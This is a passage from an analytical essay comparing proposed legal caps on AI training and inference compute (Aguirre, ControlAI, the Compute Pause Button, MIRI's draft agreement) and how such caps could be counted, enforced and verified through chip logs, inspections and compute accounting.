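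He thinks a cap this high can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent human-level AI that could badly disrupt society.

The counting method in *Keep the Future Human* makes its cap much stricter than the number alone would. The rules in its appendixes start from a model's output and add up every computation that could have changed it. The total includes pretraining, post-training, data preparation and running the model, as well as the compute used for other models that supplied training material. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a large one that took 6 × 10^26. The small model's official total is then just over 6 × 10^26. If the developer also used answers from a second large model of the same size, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^27 and the small model would be illegal, although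 training it took a thousandth of the permitted compute.

This closes one loophole but leaves two others. The count stops wherever a human has made a significant change to the input, so a dispute over what "significant" means could decide whether a model is legal. The count also excludes models that a developer trains and then rejects on human judgement. A company could train twenty models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best, and report 5 × 10^26 FLOP after using 10^28.

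A legal limit would also need a rule for counting operations of different precision. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth some $5 million. A B200 is faster than an H100, but it is ten times faster only if it uses much less precise arithmetic. In 2024 he had suggested standardising on 16-bit operations, with conversion factors for other precisions.

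### Why limit speed as well as the total

A limit on total training compute can leave inspectors little time to stop a run before it reaches the cap. A cluster of 100,000 H100s runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's ceiling. If it trains a single model without a break, it reaches the cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. An inspector has that long to find the run, work out what it is and act. With the 700,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, the inspector would have 17 days. At ControlAI's ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, the same run would take more than three years.

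A limit on capacity therefore gains time. Under ControlAI's lower thresholds, too, a data centre just small enough not to need a compute licence would take over three years to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which a training licence becomes necessary. Capacity is also easier to check than total compute. An inspector can calculate a data centre's capacity from the number and type of its chips, but calculating the total requires months of records, which a developer could falsify.

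A developer could get round the capacity limit by training one model across several linked data centres, each of them legal. The limit on total training compute would still cover that run, and the capacity limit in turn covers a gap in the total limit.

The other weakness is that a training cap does not limit how the developer uses its chips after training. A developer that stops at the cap still owns 100,000 chips and can use all of them to run the model. Suppose the model is the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. Even if the chips run at only a tenth of their assumed speed, the cluster produces some 12 million tokens a second. Aguirre puts the pace of human thought at about seven tokens a second, so by volume this is the output of nearly 1.8 million people, and the cluster could sustain it around the clock.

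Aguirre limits the speed of inference because a model that is safe enough as one assistant may be dangerous when a million copies do research together, or when one copy works thousands of times faster than its overseers. The limit applies to a whole system of connected models and software, so an owner could not escape it by running many copies that work together.

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s also seems too high for this purpose. He estimated in 2024 that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to keep up with human thought, which would mean the ceiling allows the equivalent of only 10,000 to 100,000 people. But he relied on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4, which at two operations per parameter implies a model with 280 trillion parameters. The leaked figure was almost certainly meant to be 560 billion, in which case the ceiling would allow the equivalent of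 about 10 million to 100 million people.

### From an American request to an international agency

Aguirre calls adopting these limits a "gate closure". Keep the Future Human gives an example in which the US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. (Factories there make few advanced chips, so Aguirre probably means chips designed in the United States, which would cover most of the world.) The US government also presses other countries to do the same, and tells them it may lift its own pause if they refuse.

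Within about a year, the government makes the arrangement compulsory. Developers must register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and hardware owners must report how much computation their hardware has done. Chip makers must add controls so that a connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s keeps working only if a remote "governor" regularly gives permission. By default, the governor is the company that sold the chips.

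The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members hold their own chip makers to requirements at least as strict as the American ones. They use export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries that stay out, and countries that join can get technical help. Finally, the chips report directly to the agency as well as to their owners. The agency and the members agree on limits that become law in each member state. The agency can lower the limits if algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can offer something like a proof of safety.

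The order of these steps is the best thing about the plan. In a race, whoever stops first risks falling behind. Here the United States adopts a cap first, but at a level no American company had yet reached, so it gives up little while it waits for a response. If none comes, it can carry out its threat to resume. A cap at 10^24 FLOP could not have started this way, because the first country to adopt it would have had to withdraw its best products.

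The early steps are fragile, though, because they depend on one government. President Biden's reporting rule required far less of developers, and it did not outlast his presidency. Aguirre also makes the whole sequence depend on at least the United States and China each deciding, for their own reasons, that they do not want superintelligence, and no procedure can guarantee that decision.

### Liability below the cap

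A cap at 10^27 FLOP would still allow very capable models, so Aguirre also proposes strict liability for those he considers most dangerous, which combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Victims would not have to prove that whoever built or operated the system was negligent. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover full damages from any one of the companies involved, and the companies would then divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could order a halt to training that endangered the public.

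A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was controllable or lacked one of the three properties. Regulation would follow the same scheme, with the compute cap at the top.

| System | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | A safety case in some uses |
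| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety plan | A guarantee of bounded risk, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in the second row, so OpenAI could have trained it freely under his proposal. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein structures, is in the same row because it is strong only in intelligence.

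Liability could be applied quickly, because developers are already liable for some harms and a legislature could clarify the law at once. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre hopes that clearer liability would lead companies to decline to build systems they could not control. But the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a catastrophe that would leave no working court or no surviving victim. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right tool for preventing large-scale risks, and wants licensing to take over as regulators become ready.

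One of Aguirre's exemptions looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did when he wrote it. A developer can avoid strict liability by providing credible estimates that its system stays below compute thresholds at least ten times lower than the caps, which could mean 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models are below 10^26 FLOP. Some of them might still exceed the thresholds under Aguirre's stricter counting, or because of the speed at which a popular service runs. A legislature could also choose a lower figure. But at 10^26 FLOP, some of the most capable models in the world might qualify for the exemption.

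### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus more on making a limit physically difficult to breach than on where to set it. Their "pause button" is a set of controls, mostly drawn from earlier work by MIRI researchers, that would let governments temporarily halt all training above a threshold.

It is slightly unclear whether the 10^25 FLOP limit in the Compute Pause Button is strict. The paper mentions 10^25 as an example of an "initial ceiling" from other regulatory proposals and says that crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, which sounds like regulation rather than a halt. But Koopmanschap and Barten record it as a strict threshold, and Koopmanschap's later reading deserves some weight because he worked on both papers. A strict limit also fits the purpose of a pause. It would stop any new run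 at least half the size of GPT-4's, whereas ControlAI and Aguirre would allow runs a hundred times larger than the limit.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would intervene at three points:

- Technical controls act on the chips. Manufacturers could build in a ceiling on operations, require a renewable licence for continued use, or restrict a chip to working with a fixed group of others.
- Traceability means following chips and key materials from the factory to the user. It requires a global registry, a documented chain of custody and sellers who verify their customers.
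- Regulatory controls determine how much compute exists and who may have it, through export controls and quotas on chip production.

They compare these to the legs of a tripod, and the comparison is apt because each measure needs the others. A built-in ceiling cannot limit a chip that was smuggled out before the ceiling was added. A registry can show where a chip went but cannot switch it off. Without a law, neither the manufacturer nor the buyer has to take part.

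At each point, someone must set the rule, someone must enforce it and someone must check that enforcement worked. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxation. The tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages before it can be spent, and auditors look for unpaid tax. A chip built not to exceed its limit is like withholding. Fining a data centre for exceeding the cap is like demanding back taxes, and it happens after the model already exists, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues put so much effort into controls that work in advance.

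An expert panel would regularly review their limit and could lower it when a new model matched the previous best model's scores on a broad set of tests with less compute. If the new model used a quarter of the compute, for instance, the panel might cut the limit from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause because they can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. The tests are better suited to adjusting a compute limit, although the panel would always be reacting to a method that developers already had.

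The plans also differ in which chips they would control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only the Pause Button would limit chip production. Only *A Narrow Path* has measures to find undeclared data centres, including satellites, surveillance flights and electricity monitoring. The other two plans would therefore be less likely to catch a violator with a secret stock of old chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will exists or that all the hardware is ready.

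### What ControlAI asked legislators for

To promote its plan to governments, ControlAI wrote policy briefs for American and British lawmakers and a general version for other countries. It proposed that Britain turn its AI Security Institute, an advisory body, into an independent regulator of models above certain compute thresholds. In the general brief, it proposed that other countries do the same with their own institutes.

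The American regulator would have a bipartisan panel of commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Fees from the companies it oversaw could fund the regulator. A separate board would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down. On 14 March 2025, ControlAI sent the White House nearly the same proposal in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). ControlAI also urged President Trump to negotiate "the biggest deal in human history", in which other countries would accept American standards for reducing the risk and pay a share of the cost.

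ControlAI dropped the cap on training compute when it turned its plan into a request to American officials. Both American documents include the licences at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s but omit the prohibitions at 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. They would ban superintelligence and the other dangerous capabilities outright, but a regulator could license a training run of any size if it found the model acceptable.

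Legislators have signed even more general statements. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI campaign statement which warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and called on the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It did not ask for a ban or include a FLOP figure. The statement at the head of the American brief says that the United States must control the development of dangerous AI, and leaves the thresholds to the pages that follow. The signatures show that many politicians take the danger seriously, which a cap would need, but a legislator could sign either statement and still vote against a cap at 10^27 FLOP or any other level.

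By 2026, ControlAI was publicly demanding a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour argue for it without specifying a compute limit. They oppose banning new data centres in the United States alone, partly because companies could build abroad and partly because better algorithms would let existing data centres produce ever stronger models. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost about $43,000 to train, and that training an equivalent now costs $73. This nearly 600-fold fall is as much an argument against any fixed compute cap as against a ban on new data centres.

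Instead, they want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Members would monitor one another, and countries that broke the rules would face escalating penalties, from export controls to trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour also recognise a right of self-defence against states that pursue superintelligence. The delayed start addresses the fear of stopping alone, because a country can sign without holding back until the others are bound too. But without a compute limit, inspectors would have nothing to measure before a model existed, which was also a gap in the 2023 draft's ban on human-level AI.

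## Late 2025: MIRI's draft agreement and its much lower limit

ControlAI and Aguirre set their caps above the training compute of every model that existed in early 2025. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) proposed a lower cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same number as in the 2023 treaty draft. By their own count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more.

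Their draft has fifteen articles, each with notes on its reasoning and historical precedents, which makes it the most detailed proposal for a compute cap so far. Scher and colleagues republished it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on AI safety and ethics.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same training limits as the November agreement and much of the same wording. The two texts differ in who would govern and how much research they would ban. The November text looks like the later version, because one of its notes still mentions the "International Superintelligence Agency", a body that only the book's treaty would create.

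### What a developer could still train

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running models that already exist | Permitted, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |

Scher and colleagues call the lower limit the "Monitored Threshold", but it works as a strict licensing requirement. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government would give an expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, access to all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would then each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. Once training began, the agency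 could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. Article IV of the book's treaty is a little easier on developers, because a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

The agreement fixes two faults in the 2023 draft. That draft counted only 32-bit operations, which modern training runs hardly use. Scher and colleagues would count the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the total by switching to lower-precision numbers. The 2023 draft also banned human-level AI without giving inspectors a way to recognise it. The new text presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to count FLOP. No inspector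 could safely test for superintelligence itself, which the text defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The draft agreement counts compute less thoroughly than Aguirre's proposal. Its limits apply to each training run, and the articles have no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could ask to post-train an old model twenty times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. The total also excludes the compute used to train another model whose answers serve as training data. Inspectors could refuse such requests, since they would see the data and could keep these techniques off the approved list. However, they would rely on their own judgement, whereas Aguirre's proposal uses a formula.

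### Why existing models stay in use

Anyone could keep using a model trained before the agreement took effect, however much compute its training had used, partly because developers have published the parameters of many large models and no government can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues think governments can still prevent major changes to those models, so further training of an old model would count as post-training and have to stay below 10^23 FLOP.

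For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about a quarter of one per cent of its original training compute. By the formula for training compute, it is enough to train the model on about 41 billion more tokens, or perhaps 400,000 books. The owner could keep the model up to date or adapt it to a new job, but could not retrain it from scratch.

A new general model trained from scratch would have to stay under 10^24 FLOP, and at first it would be worse than models that people could already use legally. Few developers would train one, so the agreement would largely end the training of new general models and leave the owners of the best old ones in a strong position. Scher and colleagues cite, among other precedents, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty was meant to hinder the development of bigger warheads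 but did not require either country to give up its existing ones.

The exemption becomes riskier with every year of delay. It relies on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do that, governments must control inference as well as training, which would be far more intrusive. An agreement signed in late 2026 would exempt much stronger models than those they judged.

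### Sixteen chips for two years

A ban on large training runs would do little if developers could hide large clusters, so the agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find and register clusters above this size. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

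Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by working out how long 16 chips would take to break the cap. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Its speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, and they assume that a well-run cluster achieves half its peak, so the two adjustments cancel out:

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

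The table gives the times for other clusters. The middle column applies the same arithmetic to the post-training limit.

| H100s | To 10^22 FLOP | To 10^23 FLOP | To 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |

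MIRI points out that a two-year training run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might notice it. The chance of detection is reasonable protection against a new model above the cap, but it is much weaker protection against excessive post-training, because the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could start from one of the best published models and pass the post-training limit in under eleven weeks. This violation is more worrying because post-training has added so much to models' abilities. Ten such owners working together could also reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The agreement would treat their chips as a single cluster, but an inspector would have to discover the connection first.

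The 16-chip limit is also a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. A note to the book's treaty says 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because clusters become harder to find as they get smaller, and MIRI concedes that even 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Acting only by consensus, the Council would set policy, appoint the head of the agency and approve surprise inspections. Each member could also veto the agency's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that a small council can change the rules more quickly than a large one.

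The vetoes would make the cap hard to raise, as Scher and colleagues intend, but just as hard to lower. In an emergency the head of the agency could lower the cap at once, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If developers found better training methods despite the research ban, they could train more capable models under the same cap, and either government could block a reduction to make up for this.

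Surprise inspections have the same weakness. They need consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The agreement partly compensates by relying on the two countries' intelligence services. Each country would run its own verification effort, and the agency would have to share everything it learned with both.

The book's treaty has no such vetoes. Its council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and most decisions would need only a majority. Eight members could vote to send inspectors to a suspected site in the United States or China. But the other members could also outvote either country on the future of its AI industry, which gives both less reason to sign.

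The agency could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exceptions could allow supervised training above 10^24 FLOP. Under the November agreement, either Council member could veto an exception, while the book's treaty would require a two-thirds vote to grant one. The exceptions would preserve some of the most useful applications of AI, but someone would have to judge whether a large medical model was limited to medicine.

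The 2023 draft had no penalties, but Scher and colleagues' draft includes several. Members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not the offending country had signed. Yudkowsky had already demanded airstrikes in 2023, and the draft adds legal conditions. The attacking state would have to use proportionate force, explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it could not annex territory.

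A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face military action after leaving. Scher and colleagues intend these terms to keep a country from joining, building up its chip industry under the agreement, and then leaving to race ahead in AI.

### Getting to the cap and getting out of it

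Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route to the agreement in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Next, senior officials would set up secure channels, tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year. In the third stage, the governments would negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them. The cap would take effect only in the fourth stage.

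The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, because advance notice of large runs makes a misunderstanding less likely. They also require very little of either side, but the hard decision to give up building the next model then comes all at once, when the cap takes effect.

In the last two stages, governments would prepare for superintelligence and then build it safely. The articles themselves have no end date and no test for lifting the cap. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary:

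- Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and keep dangerous systems from spreading.
- A single, globally monitored project does the development, and proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The monitored project resembles MAGIC, the joint laboratory from the 2023 proposals, but it would start work after the safety research had succeeded. Researchers would also have better material than under the 2023 draft, because they could keep studying the largest existing models. They would still have to reach a consensus about superintelligence without a superintelligent system to test. Amending the agreement would again require the consent of both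 Washington and Beijing.

All this could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. One objection is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, making a long halt unnecessary. They reply that the first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough may be too dangerous to trust. They accept that the plan might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they would not rely on it.

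### Why the limit is below models that already existed

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The cap would prohibit anyone from training models like these again, although MIRI does not consider them, or models trained with far more compute, dangerous in the relevant sense.

MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, or even a model that could do AI research on its own. Researchers have measured how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its training compute rises, but real-world abilities are hard to predict from those errors. The measurements also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the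 methods available when the agreement begins.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison is a good argument for stopping, though it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there is a cliff. It does not help to choose between a limit of 10^24 and, say, 10^25, and it leaves out the downside of braking, although MIRI acknowledges elsewhere that too low a limit would waste a huge amount of value.

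The better evidence for the 10^24 limit is that developers have trained much larger models without catastrophe. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute. That suggests 10^24 was safe with 2025 methods, and the factor of 500 can serve as a safety margin as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the margin would last a little under six years.

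The limit was below the frontier when MIRI proposed it, but by less than it appears from the raw number, because some of the gap with the 2025 frontier would close before the agreement started. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the proposal. By then, on the same estimate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 had achieved in 2025, so the first models trained under the cap could roughly match DeepSeek-R1.

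MIRI also worried that frontier models might already be close to dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If models that can do AI research became widespread, a cap would be much harder to maintain, because anyone who had one could use it to look for ways to train with less compute. These are good reasons to stop early, but they do not determine a specific limit, and MIRI says it is not committed to the one it proposed.

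### The ban on AI research

The threefold annual fall is also why Scher and colleagues would restrict research. If the fall continued, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to one chip within about two and a half years to keep the same protection. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have time to see gradual progress weaken the cap, but a jump might give no warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a training cap would not affect it.

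The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites and on better designs and manufacturing techniques for AI chips. The agency would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

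The book's treaty goes further. It would restrict any improvement, however small, to the methods behind frontier models, and all research into approaches to AI beyond machine learning. It would also let inspectors track the whereabouts of former AI researchers, while the November agreement mentions only their employment. Scher and colleagues evidently tried to narrow the ban, but phrases such as "significantly increase" leave much to the agency's discretion.

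To enforce the ban, each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only hundreds of the roughly 5,000 technical staff they estimate work at leading AI companies are critical to frontier development. But some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on an alternative approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch than a large project.

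The ban would stop much of the normal work in machine learning, because finding ways to train better models with less compute is a central aim of the field. Researchers may not know that a result is forbidden until they have discovered it, and the agreement provides secure channels for reporting such discoveries. At MIRI's rate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the approval rules would apply to experiments costing about $10,000 or more. Chip designers would have to stop making AI chips faster or more efficient, even for customers who only wanted to run old models more cheaply.

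Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop capabilities from rising once compute is fixed. They cite precedents, including the American rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. They note that American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question.

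Scher and colleagues also admit that a state could abuse the power to monitor training runs and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous to liberty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear sites and control exports. Scher and colleagues think narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries could limit abuse of the new powers.

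This reply is only partly convincing. It assumes that someone will make a superintelligence obey, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely with present methods. If they are right, the risk of extinction is the strongest case for the research ban, and the danger of dictatorship adds less. The safeguards also depend on independent courts and a free press, and one of the two governments in charge would be China's. A reader who thinks the risk of extinction is near 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use to make their case, may accept these drawbacks anyway, but they are much harder to justify for someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

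If governments won't accept the ban, they could still adopt the training limits and lower them regularly. But they would then have to agree on each reduction and find ever smaller clusters, which the ban is meant to prevent.

### Four plans and a thousandfold difference

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. The table adds MIRI's agreement to the three plans already compared.

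| Plan | Strict: training | Strict: post-training | Strict: speed | Regulated: training | Regulated: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | none | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none | none |
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 FLOP | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | none | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |

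MIRI's strict limit on training is a thousand times lower than the 10^27 FLOP proposed by ControlAI and Aguirre, mainly because the plans rely on the cap for different things. ControlAI and Aguirre left room for growth by setting the cap at about twice the compute of Grok 4. They expect other controls to stop a dangerous model well before it reaches the cap. *A Narrow Path* uses licences and capability bans for this, while Aguirre's plan uses liability and safety cases. MIRI doubts that any regulator could recognise such a model in time, so it wants developers to stay far from the frontier.

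None of the four plans sets its cap at the size of the largest existing run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as a government that only wanted to freeze the frontier might. Under such a cap, models would still become more capable as methods improved. MIRI notes that stopping all further progress, perhaps to protect jobs, would require a limit low enough that no new model could surpass the old ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing a freeze, since their Pause Button would halt large new runs, but their limit of 10^25 FLOP was already a fiftieth of the largest run in 2025.

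MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes that the dangerous level is above the best existing model. It recommends a limit below the frontier because it cannot tell how far existing models are from that level. The exemption for existing models makes such a low limit easier to adopt than it was in the 2023 draft, but the first country to adopt it would still have to give up the next generation of models.

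A repeat of the DeepSeek-R1 run, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be under the Pause Button's limit and too small to require ControlAI's training licence or registration under Aguirre's rule. But MIRI's agreement would make it illegal, and the other members would presume that the developer was trying to build a superintelligence.

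## How a cap would be enforced, and the cluster size at which detection fails

A government that gives up its next generation of AI models will want to know that its rivals have done the same. It cannot tell by looking at a data centre from outside, because the same chips can train an illegal model, run a legal one or forecast the weather. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore start from the principle that somebody must monitor any group of chips large enough to break an agreement. Enforcers must then keep monitored chips within the rules, stop new chips from leaving the monitored system, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

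Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first task to fail as caps are lowered. The other tasks depend more on engineering and access, and researchers have worked on them since the month the pause letter was published.

### Logs on the chip and spot checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check a training run after it has happened. (Chinchilla was an early DeepMind language model.) While a large model trains, each chip stores and repeatedly updates a share of the model's parameters, which inspectors would use as evidence of the run.

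1. At random moments, software built into the chip (firmware) copies the parameters and computes a hash from them, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The chip stores the hash and its owner keeps the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
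4. The developer matches each hash to a transcript. Both sides then confirm, by re-running parts of the training, that it would have produced those parameters. The transcript also gives the total compute.

In principle, the inspectors never see the model or the data. They need to find only one chip from an illegal run, so they can check a sample of chips.

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s, a chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so a run needs at least 386 chips to finish in that time. If the world has 20 million chips, about the number Koopmanschap and Barten give, those 386 are one in 52,000. A random sample of n chips misses all of them with probability (1 − 1/52,000)^n, which falls to 10% when n is about 119,000. Shavit also allows for the chance that a chip used in the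 run recorded nothing that month, which raises the sample to about 126,000 chips a month, or 1.5 million a year.

The table applies his formula to three caps. He assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 386 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10^25 | 3,860 | 150,000 | 150 |
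| 10^27 | 386,000 | 1,500 | 2 |

A violator gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more rounds of checks. However, the guarantee of detection covers only runs that reach at least twice the cap, and extending it to every run above the cap would double the number of inspections.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A cap at 10^24 would need more than five times as many, which would still be a small agency by government standards. Getting the chips to keep these logs would be harder. Nvidia has used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, so the general method has a precedent. But many chips already in use lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and firmware cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing. Shavit would leave some chips unmonitored until someone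 solves that problem. The sample would also miss any chips that are not on the list from which it is drawn.

### Keeping declared chips within the rules

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart looked for verification methods that could withstand a government willing to spend billions on cheating. Most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but they found that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for new technology. For example, an inspector who can walk through a data centre and read the code does not need a specially designed chip. The drawback is a loss of secrecy, since the code and parameters of a frontier model may be among a government's most sensitive information.

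Inspectors could enforce a cap through compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have run. Inspectors confirm as many of those jobs as they can, then add up the unexplained chip time. If the chips could not have completed a training run above the cap in that time, the site passes.

The lower the cap, the more exactly an operator must account for its chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Under a cap of that size, if unexplained hours over a year could be combined into one training run, the operator would have to account for about 99.7% of the site's time. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the same site could leave three years unexplained. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so even an honest operator's figures would be hard to reconcile to within a fraction of a per cent.

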